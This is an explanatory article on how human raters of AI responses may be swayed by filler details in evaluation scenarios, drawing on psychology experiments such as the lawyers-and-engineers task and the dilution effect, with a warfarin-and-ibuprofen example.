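# How human raters interpret scenario details when scoring AI responses

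## How a scenario detail can enter a score

Scenario-based evaluation tests an AI system on made-up situations. An author writes a scenario, which may be a single question from an imaginary user or a longer account of that user's circumstances. The AI system responds, and a rater reads both and scores the response. Some evaluations replace the rater with an automated judge, which is another language model. Researchers often use the method in medicine and mental health, where a good answer for one patient can be a poor answer for another.

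A scenario consists largely of details, which are single facts such as the user's age or job. The rater has to decide which details matter, and that decision can change the score even when the response stays the same. Few studies have tested how raters of AI responses decide this. Much of the evidence comes from psychology experiments and surveys in which people judged something other than AI responses, so applying it to AI evaluation requires some caution.

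### From scenario to score

Specialists in the field often write the tasks. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), clinical experts wrote them. Each task has a rubric, a set of written criteria for scoring. Each criterion is one claim about the ideal response, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). An expert marks the claim true or false for each model, and a second clinician reviews the criteria and their weights.

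Raters have more freedom when they score broad qualities. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), human raters scored answers about psychiatry for accuracy, completeness and safety. They knew that language models had written all the answers, but not which model had written each one. Hiding the source prevents a model's reputation from affecting the score, but details in the patient's question can still affect it.

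In a live interview, the conversation adds to what the scenario's author wrote. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) used 60 scenarios from clinical exams in which someone acts as the patient. Clinicians played the patients, two versions of a model interviewed them, and psychiatrists and an automated judge rated the transcripts. The trained version sent a median of 60 messages per interview with these clinicians, compared with 16 with a simulated patient. Raters can therefore see far more material from the same scenario in one setting than in another.

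Evaluators then turn the ratings into a result for the model. They may average the ratings, count how often raters prefer one model to another, or report the share of responses that meet some standard. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, reports that one clinician reviewed 56 responses to heart-related questions and found 34 of them (60.7%) clinically acceptable.

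### Why the detail is there

Suppose a user writes: "I'm 41, I teach at a primary school and I take warfarin. I've had a headache since Tuesday and my sister gets married on Saturday. Can I take ibuprofen?" Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, a blood thinner.

The author included the warfarin to test whether the system detects the combination. The wedding adds realism, since people with headaches do mention why they want relief. The author took the age from a list so that users across the whole set would be between 20 and 80. The school was accidentally left over from an earlier draft about a contagious rash.

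A detail is relevant if it should change what counts as a good response and filler otherwise, whatever the author's reason for including it. An age of 41 is probably filler. In the version where the list supplied 80, the age may well matter, because older people have a higher risk of bleeding.

Political scientists who write scenarios for survey experiments have had the same difficulty. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) distinguish "filler" context, which only adds text, from "charged" context, which may affect how people react to the fact under study. A president's favourite highway is filler. They cite earlier work by Bansak and colleagues, which found that people associate a politician's previous occupation and number of children with other things that matter to the judgment, even though these details look just as harmless. An author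 of AI scenarios might also mention a job or children to make a user seem real.

A rater who treats a detail as relevant is often right, because writers usually include details on purpose. Guides for exam writers come close to requiring this. Boston University's *Best Practices in Multiple Choice Question Writing* (2025) advises writers to include only the information that a candidate needs to answer the question. NCCPA's *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020), from the American body that certifies physician assistants, is a little looser. It advises writers to add information that creates a realistic clinical picture and leave out irrelevant information that may mislead. The wedding would probably be acceptable under the NCCPA checklist but not under the Boston University guide. Both guides are about exam candidates, not raters of AI responses, but a clinician who rates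 medical answers has probably sat many such exams and learned to use every detail in the question.

The philosopher Paul Grice described the assumption behind this habit. He observed that conversation is usually cooperative to some degree, and he set out maxims that cooperative speakers follow. The only maxim in his category of Relation is "Be relevant" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). Listeners expect this, so when somebody tells them a fact, they assume it bears on the matter at hand and try to work out how. The linguists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later wrote that communicated information "comes with a guarantee of relevance". *Judgement in a Social Context* (Schwarz, 1993) applied their phrase to research participants. Psychologists have tested that claim by changing what participants hear about the source of a description.

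The guarantee fails when an author adds a filler detail without marking it as filler. According to Schwarz, researchers do this far more readily in their studies than in ordinary talk, and participants have no reason to suspect it. Participants also cannot find out by asking, because the researcher has fixed the wording in advance and an interviewer asked what it means may only reply, "Whatever it means to you". Schwarz was writing about experiments and survey interviews, but many rating tasks also have a fixed text, a scale and nobody to ask.

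Raters can also overlook details that matter. Someone who has read a hundred scenarios full of incidental details, such as weddings and pets, may start to skim and miss a mention of warfarin.

### How the detail moves the score

A detail can change what the ideal response is. If a user with a headache asks about taking a painkiller, "Yes, take it with food" is reasonable for many adults but dangerous for somebody on warfarin. The rater should score that answer much lower when the scenario mentions warfarin. A rubric can make this explicit with a heavily weighted criterion that the response must warn about bleeding.

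A detail can also change what a rater believes about facts the scenario doesn't state. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans to read about an unnamed country that would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. They then answered questions about ten other features of the country, such as its wealth, religion and trade, as they had been ten years earlier. In the plainest version of the scenario, the two groups gave different answers on all ten. Those told that the country was a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian ally of the United States.

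Dafoe and colleagues call the condition that failed here information equivalence. Let Z be the stated fact (1 for a democracy, 0 for a non-democracy) and B a reader's beliefs about the background. The condition is

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0),

which means that a change in the stated fact leaves the background beliefs alone. The researchers tried to restore it by telling some readers that the situation was general and not about a specific country in the news. This did not help. Spelling out the country's trade, alliances and military strength narrowed the gaps on those points and on closely related ones, but large gaps remained on others, including region and religion. An author who tries the same remedy in an AI evaluation also hands the rater more details to sort.

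These were survey respondents judging a foreign policy problem, and the main finding, that people were less willing to use force against a democracy, held in every version. Still, raters of AI responses probably make similar inferences. A rater who reads "primary school" may assume that the user is a woman, or spends the day among children with colds, or can follow a medicine leaflet without help. Some of these guesses are sensible and can justify a different score if the guessed fact is relevant. But the scenario's writer may never have intended that fact, and two raters who guess differently are in effect scoring answers to two different users.

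Some score changes have neither justification. One rater may take a point off for completeness because the response never mentions the wedding. Another may like teachers and want the answer to be warmer. A longer scenario can also make scores less accurate, even if every added fact is harmless. In experiments on trade deals and nuclear strikes, with about 4,500 respondents each, Brutger and colleagues found that extra context weakened the effect of the fact they were studying, and that poorer recall of that fact could explain why. A rater who forgets the warfarin will give too high a score to a response that ignores it.

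Evaluators cannot tell from the score alone how a detail affected it. A rater might take off half a point because they spotted a real danger or because the response didn't offer congratulations on the wedding. Evaluators need the rater's reasons, or they need scores for versions of the scenario with and without the detail so they can estimate the size of its effect.

### What a filler detail can do to the results

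The pattern of the change matters as well as its size. In an example with invented numbers, models A and B answer the same scenarios, raters score their responses from 1 to 5, and the pass mark is 3.5. The author then adds a filler detail, and each model's responses stay the same.

| Invented case | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler detail | 4.2 | 3.9 | Both pass, A leads |
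| The detail lowers both scores by 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | A leads, B fails |
| The detail lowers A and raises B | 3.6 | 4.1 | Both pass, B leads |
| Raters split over the detail | 4.2 | 3.9 | Both pass, A leads, agreement falls |

An equal drop in both models' scores doesn't change which one ranks higher, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether B is safe enough to release. If A falls to 3.6 while B rises to 4.1, the pass decisions stay the same but the ranking reverses. This could happen if A's answers are brief and B tends to comment on everything the user mentions, including a wedding.

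A split among raters is harder to see because it can leave the mean score unchanged. Suppose five raters originally gave one of A's responses 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. With the wedding in the scenario, three of them admire the response for sticking to the medical question and give it 5, while two find it cold and give it 3. The mean is 4.2 both times.

Filler details could affect results in real evaluations that use cut-off points. In the review of heart-related answers, nine further responses were acceptable apart from minor issues, and counting them raises the share from 60.7% to 76.8%. A filler detail could sway a rater's decision about whether an omission is a minor issue or no issue. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* applies a cut-off earlier, keeping a task only if three leading models average below 0.60 on the rubric. One of its five tasks has an average of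 0.57. The rule selects for difficulty, but it would also favour a task on which models scored badly because the criteria included a filler detail. There is no sign that this happened in those five tasks, and the second clinician's review is one safeguard against it.

### Agreement between raters

Evaluators usually check ratings by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how far different raters give the same item the same score. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes the common statistics:

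- The intraclass correlation, for numeric scores, is the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items, as opposed to differences between raters or random error.
- Cohen's kappa, for two raters and a set of categories, corrects the share of items on which they agree (Pₒ) for the share that chance would produce (Pₑ): κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).
- Krippendorff's alpha, which handles any number of raters, several types of scale and missing scores, compares the observed disagreement (Dₒ) with the disagreement that chance would produce (Dₑ): α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

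If two raters agree on 80% of items and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, their kappa is 0.6. All three statistics equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

Raters may agree because the instructions are clear and the data straightforward, but they can also agree because they have all made the same mistake. High agreement is commonly taken to indicate the first, as in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that shared mistakes can produce agreement in annotation, which covers both labelling data and scoring AI responses. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers, several of whom accepted that high agreement does not imply correctness. Teams often pursued high agreement anyway because outsiders expect to see it. As James puts it in the standard terms, agreement is evidence of reliability,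 or consistency, but does not establish validity, which is whether the scores measure the right thing.

Raters are quite likely to make the same mistake about filler details, because most of them are used to assuming in ordinary conversation that any detail someone mentions is relevant. If all five raters take half a point off every response that ignores a wedding mentioned only as filler, their agreement stays high even though all those scores are wrong.

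Harvey and colleagues distinguish two causes of low agreement: error, where a rater did not follow the instructions, and ambiguity, where the instructions don't give enough information to determine the right rating. A split over the wedding is ambiguity if nobody told the raters what to do with personal details. Better instructions might fix that, but retraining or dismissing raters will not. Having raters score the same items again some weeks later also helps explain a disagreement. If they repeat their earlier scores but still disagree with one another, they are probably reading the scenario differently rather than scoring carelessly. Evaluators rarely run this check. Abercrombie and colleagues, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found it in just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology.

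## The lawyers and engineers experiment: telling people where a description came from

If people treat a detail as relevant because somebody chose to mention it, they should rely on it less when they learn that nobody chose it. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1991) tested this in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*. Their participants were students guessing a man's profession from a short description, not raters of AI responses.

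### The original task

The task comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed and tested 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and had written a short sketch of each. The participants read five sketches, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Another 86 people read the same sketches but were told the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Psychologists call the stated mix the base rate.

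One sketch describes Jack, a careful and ambitious 45-year-old with four children. He has no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, which fits the stereotype of an engineer. Another describes Dick, who is 30, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote Dick's sketch to give no clue to his profession.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a sketch with the mix. In its odds form it is

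O = Q × R.

Q is the odds that the man is an engineer before anyone reads the sketch, and O is the odds afterwards. R is the likelihood ratio, the probability of such a sketch for an engineer divided by its probability for a lawyer. Dick's sketch fits both professions equally well, so it carries no information. R is therefore 1, and the odds stay at those of the stated mix, O = Q = 30/70. The probability that he is an engineer is O / (1 + O), which is 0.30 here and 0.70 in the other pool.

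Jack's case has no single correct answer, because R depends on how much more common his traits are among engineers than among lawyers. If they are four times as common, the probability that he is an engineer is about 63% in the pool with 30 engineers and 90% in the pool with 70. R cancels out when the two groups are compared, so the odds should be 5.44 times as high in the pool with 70 engineers.

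The participants' answers hardly differed between the pools. Across the five sketches, the mean answer was 50% in the group told of 30 engineers and 55% in the group told of 70. For Dick, the median was 50% in both groups. But when Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man drawn at random, with no sketch, people correctly answered 30% and 70%. They knew how to use the proportion of engineers but largely ignored it once they had a sketch, even an uninformative one. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by how closely a sketch resembles their idea of an engineer, a shortcut they called representativeness.

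### A psychologist's sketch and a computer's

Schwarz and colleagues thought the instructions had encouraged people to rely on the sketches. Participants read that psychologists had produced the sketches from interviews and tests, and that experts could judge them very accurately. They were also promised a bonus for coming close to the experts' answers. A cooperative listener could reasonably conclude that the researcher wanted the sketches used.

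Their first experiment involved 44 students visiting an open house at the University of Heidelberg's psychology department. All read a German version of Jack's sketch and were told that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Half read it as a typed paragraph attributed to a psychologist or researcher. The others read the same sentences on a computer printout and were told that the computer had drawn them at random from a file on the man.

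The researchers also varied how they framed the task. In the psychology version, students were told that psychologists had collected the information and were good at the task. In the statistics version, they were told that unspecified "researchers" had collected it and that statisticians were good at the task. Each of the four combinations had 11 students. The table gives their mean estimates of the probability that the man was an engineer.

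| Framing of the task | A person wrote the sketch | A computer drew the sentences at random |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 76% | 40% |
| Statistics | 55% | 74% |

In the psychology version, the computer story lowered the mean from 76% to 40%, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p < .005). Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how strongly the students weighed the sketch, with an R of about 7.4 for the mean of 76% and about 1.6 for 40%. The students treated the same hobbies as only weak evidence when they were told the computer story, but as strong evidence otherwise.

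In the statistics version, the computer story had the opposite effect, though less reliably (p = .10). Schwarz and colleagues suggest that people who are thinking about statistics regard a random sample as representative and therefore trust it more. They had considered this possibility in advance but made no firm prediction.

The groups were small, and the printout also looked different, with a number before each sentence. Schwarz and colleagues accept that the layout may have contributed to the result. A lower estimate also doesn't prove that the students had corrected an error, because it can be sensible to give a psychologist's selection of facts more weight than a random one. A psychologist might pick out the facts that best characterise a man.

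The second experiment, with 48 psychology undergraduates at the University of Illinois, had no computer condition, so it did not retest the finding that matters most here. In this paper, that finding is based on two groups of 11. The experiment did repeat the comparison between framings, with a mean of 69% in the psychology version and 56% in the statistics version. The difference was in the expected direction but just short of the usual threshold for significance (p < .07).

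It also tested whether people rely more on whatever changes from one question to the next. With 30 engineers in the pool, the mean estimate for Jack was 62% among students who judged only him, 73% among those who judged Dick first, and 51% among those who judged Jack against two different mixes of engineers and lawyers. Students gave the sketch more weight when the man changed between questions and less when the mix changed.

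Raters of AI responses may draw similar conclusions from a batch of scenarios. If the question about headaches stays the same while the user's age, job and family change, a rater could reasonably suppose that the evaluation is about those details, even if the scenario writer changed them only for variety.

### Watching the draw

Participants in these studies had to trust that the descriptions were selected at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, let some participants watch the selection. They gave 97 students at the University of Constance six sketches, including Jack's and Dick's. About half read the original instructions. The others saw ten sheets of paper, marked E for engineer or L for lawyer in the stated proportions, with a sketch on the back of each. The experimenter folded the sheets and put them in an urn, and the student drew one.

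The random draw at Constance determined which man the student would judge, whereas in the Heidelberg experiment a computer supposedly chose at random which facts about a man went into his sketch. The stated mix of lawyers and engineers applies only if the man is drawn at random from the pool, so seeing the draw gave students a reason to use the mix.

Across the six sketches, the gap between the two pools grew from 9.8 percentage points to 17.3. The change was larger for Dick:

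| Estimate that Dick is an engineer | Pool with 30% engineers | Pool with 70% engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, if the sketch carries no information | 30% | 70% |
| Kahneman and Tversky, random draw asserted (median) | 50% | 50% |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, random draw asserted (mean) | 60.0% | 61.2% |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, random draw watched (mean) | 55.6% | 73.4% |

Watching the draw brought the answers close to the correct figure in one pool and left them far too high in the other. The students' accounts also suggest a partial change. The share who said they had relied only on resemblance fell from 26% to 14%, but in both conditions about 41% said they had looked at the sketch first and considered the mix only if the sketch did not settle the question.

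Other researchers had found that people used the mix for Dick even without watching a draw. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite Wells and Harvey, whose participants gave mean estimates of 36% and 54% in the two pools, and Ginosar and Trope, who gave each person a single sketch and found an even larger gap. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the order of the sketches explains the discrepancy, because someone who has just used Jack's hobbies to guess his profession may keep looking for clues in Dick's sketch. Their own data fit this idea, but only four people in each group had read about Dick first, and the test was inconclusive (p = .086).

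Familiarity with the problem may help too. In a second experiment, the same researchers asked students how likely a football team was to have won a match, given its record that season and the half-time score. The students' answers were indistinguishable from those Bayes' rule would give. A clinician who rates medical answers may know from practice how much a patient's age should matter, while a rater without that experience has to rely more on the scenario's wording.

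### How much of the error comes from the task

Schwarz (2004), in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, argues that presenting irrelevant information as if it were relevant makes judgment errors look more common than they are in natural settings.

In a review of research on judgment, McKenzie similarly argues that many apparent errors come from assumptions that suit people's normal surroundings, and that people often adjust when a task makes clear that those assumptions don't hold. Gigerenzer (1991) goes further in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, claiming that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning don't violate probability theory.

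Misleading presentation accounts for only part of the error, because some remains after researchers change the task, and these experiments don't establish exactly how large that part is. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that their Illinois students still made too little use of the mix of engineers and lawyers when they judged Jack. But Jack is a poor test of this, since anyone who thinks his traits are about two and a half times as common among engineers should answer close to the 51% those students gave. Dick is a better test, because even after watching the draw, students in the pool with 30% engineers gave estimates for him about 14 points higher than Bayes' rule would predict from the other group's answers.

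Schwarz's argument is reassuring about everyday judgment but less so about evaluations of AI systems. A scenario with unmarked filler details is just as artificial as the laboratory task, and evaluators use the resulting score directly to judge a model. If raters are sensibly interpreting misleading material, as the argument suggests, evaluators should change the material before they blame the raters.

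### An instruction for raters of AI responses

Based on the Heidelberg result, evaluators could tell raters where the details came from, for example by writing, "A computer chose some of the details in these scenarios at random." There appears to be no published test of such an instruction on raters of AI responses, so the case for it depends on an analogy with students who estimated probabilities.

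The instruction has to be true. In the headache scenario, only the user's age came from a list, so raters would need to be told that the age was picked at random and that the author included some everyday details to make the user lifelike.

The psychologists did not follow this rule. No computer had selected the sentences in the Heidelberg experiment, and at Constance every sheet in a given urn secretly carried the same sketch. Those students took part only briefly, whereas a rater may score hundreds of scenarios and notice that the supposedly random details keep mattering. Gigerenzer and colleagues raised a similar worry about the earlier studies, where the sketches were so stereotyped that people might have doubted they were drawn at random.

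Telling raters that details were chosen at random, even when true, can lead them to ignore details that matter. A program might pick warfarin at random from a list of medicines, but ibuprofen would still be dangerous for the user. A rater who takes "random" to mean "unimportant" could then give full marks to a harmful answer. The Heidelberg experiment could not have detected this mistake, because none of the facts in Jack's sketch was decisive. It would be safer to tell raters which details were chosen at random and add, "Use them wherever they would change what a good response is."

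The word "random" also needs care. In the statistics version of the Heidelberg task, the computer story, if anything, made participants rely more on the sketch. Raters who work with data might react the same way to a note that the details are "a random sample from real users", which suggests the details are representative.

The Constance experiment suggests that showing raters where the details came from could work better than telling them. During training, an evaluator could draw a new age and job for the user several times while keeping the question the same. But the Illinois experiment suggests that raters who see those details change may decide they should be judging the details, so the evaluator would have to explain the purpose of the demonstration.

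Evaluators could test the note directly by giving it to a randomly chosen half of their raters and having everyone score the same responses, some of which ignore the wedding and some of which ignore the warfarin. If the note works, raters who receive it will take fewer points off than the other raters for ignoring the wedding, but just as many for ignoring the warfarin.

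## The dilution experiments: irrelevant details that weaken a judgment

The students who read about Jack and Dick relied heavily on a description. An uninformative detail can also make people rely too little on the informative facts beside it, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Researchers have found it in judgments of students, products, court cases and coloured beads, but apparently no one has published a test with raters of AI responses.

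Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the effect in *The Dilution Effect* (1981). In one item, people predicted very different grade point averages for a student who studied 3 hours a week and one who studied 31. When the description also gave facts such as the number of plants he kept, their predictions moved towards the average, sometimes a long way. Other people had judged those facts completely irrelevant to grades, so, like Dick's sketch, the facts should not have changed the predictions.

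If raters of AI responses behave the same way, filler details will make them too lenient with bad responses and too strict with good ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the plants were a detail about the student whose grades people were predicting, while the wedding in the headache scenario is a detail about the user, and the rater is scoring the response. The experiments are a closer match when the rater has to judge the user, such as when deciding whether the AI system should have refused a suspicious request, or when the details describe the system's own conduct.

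### People who expect to justify their answers

Evaluators who worry about careless raters often ask them to explain their scores. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) tested whether irrelevant details weaken people's judgments less when people expect to justify those judgments.

One hundred sixty undergraduates predicted the grade point average of a student called Robert and the likelihood that David, a psychotherapy patient, was a child abuser. Some read only informative facts. They learned that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and that David either had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, or wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school.

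Other participants read the same facts mixed with filler details. They read that Robert's friends thought he was honest, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. They also read that David had an IQ of 110 and had hurt his back skiing. The remaining participants read additional informative facts that pointed in either the same direction as the original ones or the opposite direction.

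The researchers kept a filler item only if at least 80% of the students in a preliminary test rated it as worthless for the prediction. They also considered whether playing tennis might be a sign of an average student, which would make it correct to move the prediction towards the average. Most students in a separate group rejected that interpretation.

Before participants read anything, the researchers told half of them that they would later give a taped interview about the information people use to form impressions. The researchers promised the other half that nobody could trace their answers. They told everyone that they might or might not find the information useful, and that if they found none of it useful, they should answer 3.0 for Robert (roughly the average at Berkeley) or 6 for David (the midpoint of an 11-point scale). The table shows how far the mean predictions were from those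 default answers, so a larger number means a more extreme judgment.

| What participants read | Robert, confidential | Robert, interview expected | David, confidential | David, interview expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Filler details added | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Opposing facts added | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

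The filler details reduced this distance by 45% for Robert and 38% for David among participants whose answers were confidential, and by 82% for both men among those who expected an interview. Each figure in the table comes from only about 20 people, but the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant for both men (p < .05).

The participants who expected an interview were no more cautious than the others when they had only informative facts, and they gave more extreme answers when several facts pointed the same way. They were therefore probably not just avoiding extreme answers because of the interview. Their notes suggest that they found meaning in the irrelevant details. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability and thought this would harm his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial, and a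 third thought that playing sport showed he had plenty of energy for work.

Tetlock and Boettger also had coders rate the complexity of the notes from 1 to 7, with higher scores for people who considered several interpretations and connected them. When Robert's description included filler, mean complexity was 2.10 among participants who expected an interview and 1.50 among the others. When it gave only his study hours, the two groups hardly differed (1.35 and 1.40). Participants who wrote more complex notes about the filler also made milder predictions (r = −.46). Complexity seems to explain only part of the effect of expecting an interview, which weakened but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for complexity.

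Asking raters to be careful may therefore not help. A rater who expects to defend a score may look for a reason the wedding matters and find one. Telling raters to read every detail closely could have a similar effect, although Tetlock and Boettger did not test this. Evaluators need raters' reasons to interpret the scores, but announcing that they will ask for them may change the scores. They could test for this by telling only a randomly chosen half of the raters in advance.

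Accountability also has benefits. Participants who expected an interview generally responded more strongly to additional informative facts. In Tetlock's earlier experiments, accountability improved people's memory of the evidence and stopped them from relying too heavily on what they read first. A rater who expects to justify a score may be more likely both to notice the warfarin and to give the wedding too much weight.

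The promised interview may have encouraged participants to use every detail they were given, because its stated subject was the information people use. Tetlock and Boettger acknowledge that participants may have thought the experimenter expected this. They also predict that filler too remote to connect to the question, such as methane storms on Jupiter, would not dilute judgments. People who write AI scenarios usually add filler to make a user believable, so it is likely to be the kind that people can connect to the question.

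### Averaging, conversation and the search for support

One explanation is that people average information when they should be adding it up. On this view, each fact suggests a value on the scale, people give it a weight, and their judgment J is the weighted mean:

J = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here sᵢ is the value that fact i suggests and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose an informative fact has a value of 9 on a nine-point scale and a weight of 1. Alone, it produces a judgment of 9. If a neutral detail with a value of 5 and a weight of 0.5 joins it, the judgment falls to

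(1 × 9 + 0.5 × 5) / (1 + 0.5) = 7.67.

Three such details would lower it to 6.6. If the informative fact had a value of 1 instead, one neutral detail would raise the judgment from 1 to 2.33. One neutral detail therefore shrinks the gap between a very good case and a very bad one from 8 points to 5.33, which makes good and bad systems harder to tell apart.

The same formula gives a rough measure of how much weight Tetlock and Boettger's participants gave to the filler. In the confidential condition, the filler as a whole had about 0.8 times the weight of the informative facts for Robert and 0.6 times for David. Among participants who expected an interview, the filler had more than four and a half times the weight of the informative facts in both tasks. Averaging can describe these results, but it doesn't explain why expecting an interview would lead participants to give so much weight to details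 like a skiing injury.

The conversational account explains why people give weight to the injury. They assume the researcher mentioned it for a purpose, and someone preparing for an interview tries harder to work out what that purpose was. If the researcher no longer guarantees that the details are relevant, the neutral detail's weight should fall towards zero and the judgment in the worked example should return to 9. People could still be averaging, but a detail with no weight would not affect the average.

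Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, propose that consumers who want to know whether a product has some benefit search selectively for evidence that it does, and count an irrelevant fact as failing to confirm the benefit. In their experiments, irrelevant information weakened people's belief in the benefit even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. The effect depended on whether they had the benefit in mind while reading.

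This account does not easily explain Tetlock and Boettger's results. Across their conditions, predictions for the student who studied 3 hours were about as far below the average as those for the student who studied 31 hours were above it. If people had been searching for signs of a good student, irrelevant details should have lowered both predictions. The account can explain the symmetry only if people first accept whatever the study hours suggest, such as that Robert is a poor student, and then look for evidence to support it.

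### Withdrawing the guarantee of relevance

These explanations predict different results when people learn that some of the information may be useless. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless (2005) gave participants positive or negative information about a product, with or without uninformative details. Half the participants learned before reading that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. The uninformative details diluted judgments only among participants who did not get this warning.

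The conversational account predicts dilution in one group and none in the other, but finding this pattern does not prove that the warning worked. The difference between the groups also has to be larger than chance would readily produce.

Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed the data and found at most weak support for the conversational account. Neither his own experiment with 224 participants nor a meta-analysis of the available studies supported it. In his experiment, only people with a strong personal need for structure, roughly a preference for order and certainty, showed dilution. He also pointed out that dilution occurs outside the laboratory, for example among auditors, who have to allow for the possibility that a company's managers are deceiving them. An auditor has little reason to assume that everything the managers mention is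 relevant.

Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, answered the criticisms and argued that Kemmelmeier's explanation, which he called motivational, had its own limitations, but the exchange did not settle the matter.

An earlier experiment by Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996) suggests that both sides may be partly right. The researchers varied whether participants expected to justify their judgments and whether participants had reason to assume that the information was relevant. When participants had no such reason, dilution disappeared among those who expected to justify their judgments but remained among those who did not. The conversational account can explain the first result but not the second. A warning about irrelevant information may help people only if they have a reason to make an effort. In that case, an evaluator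 who asks raters to justify their scores should also tell them that some details may be irrelevant.

Dilution also occurs when nobody has chosen which information to present. *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1975 experiment by Shanteau with two boxes of beads. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red, and Box B held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one box, returning each before drawing the next, and participants estimated the probability that it was Box A. Two white beads make this probability about 84%. Each later pair contained one white and one red bead, which is equally likely from either box, so these pairs should not have changed the estimate.

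| Beads drawn so far | Bayes' rule | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two white | 84% | 69.3% |
| One mixed pair added | 84% | 64.0% |
| Another mixed pair added | 84% | 60.6% |

Averaging fits this pattern well. If a mixed pair is valued at 50% and the two white beads are given a weight of 1, the fall from 69.3% to 64.0% implies a weight of about 0.38 for the mixed pair. With that weight, the final estimate should be 61.0%, close to the 60.6% people gave. A conversational explanation seems less natural here because the beads came from a box, although asking people for a new estimate after each pair might suggest to them that their answer should change.

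In their own experiment, Hotaling and colleagues asked 19 students to decide which of two families a face belonged to, a task with no sentences to interpret. The top and bottom halves of each face could resemble a family strongly or weakly. Students were often less accurate with a strong half and a weak half than with the strong half alone, even when both halves resembled the same family. But they were more accurate with two weak halves than with one, which simple averaging cannot explain.

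Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, used a court case to try to stop participants from treating the details as messages from the experimenter. Their analysis covered 185 online workers who read about Siem, a man on trial over a fatal assault in Paris. Some learned that he had repeatedly threatened the victim. Others learned about the threats and also that he took long strides and wore brightly coloured clothes. When the information had no named source, the threats alone raised the mean belief that he had committed the assault by 9.3 percentage points, while the threats and irrelevant details together raised it by 4.8. When witnesses supplied the information, the threats alone raised it by 7.4 points, while the threats and irrelevant details together lowered it by 1.4.

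Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution does not have a conversational basis. Their design doesn't fully support that, because readers may assume a court hears witnesses for a reason, and the researchers still decided what went into the summary. In a second study, one participant remarked that the prosecution might lose credibility by calling someone with nothing substantial to say. A juror who reasons this way draws a conclusion from the decision to call the witness, which is a conversational inference.

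The second study also asked 100 people how convinced a jury would be. After a reliable witness had described the threats, an unreliable witness's testimony about clothes lowered the mean estimate from 71.6% to 63.8%. The estimate did not fall when the witnesses swapped roles. This may not show that a reliable source prevents dilution, because the unreliable witness's testimony about the threats had made people less convinced of Siem's guilt, so there was no increase in belief to dilute.

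Conversational assumptions probably strengthen dilution in some tasks, but dilution can occur without them. The earlier finding that students relied less on a sketch from a computer than on one from a psychologist shows that the source matters, but that sketch was informative rather than irrelevant. Evaluators could reasonably tell raters that a scenario contains filler details, but this may not remove the effect.

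### Which judgment is wrong

Two papers suggest that the error in the dilution effect lies in the judgment made without filler, which researchers usually treat as the standard when they call the milder judgment a mistake. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) reports the effect in five experiments but attributes it to how people dealt with missing evidence, not to how they combined informative and uninformative evidence. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, an earlier paper that used simple visual tasks, likewise attributes the effect to people overestimating informative evidence when they saw it alone.

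On this account, someone who knows only that Robert studies 31 hours a week may be too confident that his grades are high, and the filler details make the prediction more sensible. The bead experiment is an exception, because people's estimates were already too low before the first mixed pair. Still, evaluators who compare scores with and without a filler detail can't assume that the shorter scenario gives the correct score. They need an independent standard, such as a clinician's judgment of how dangerous ibuprofen is for a user on warfarin.

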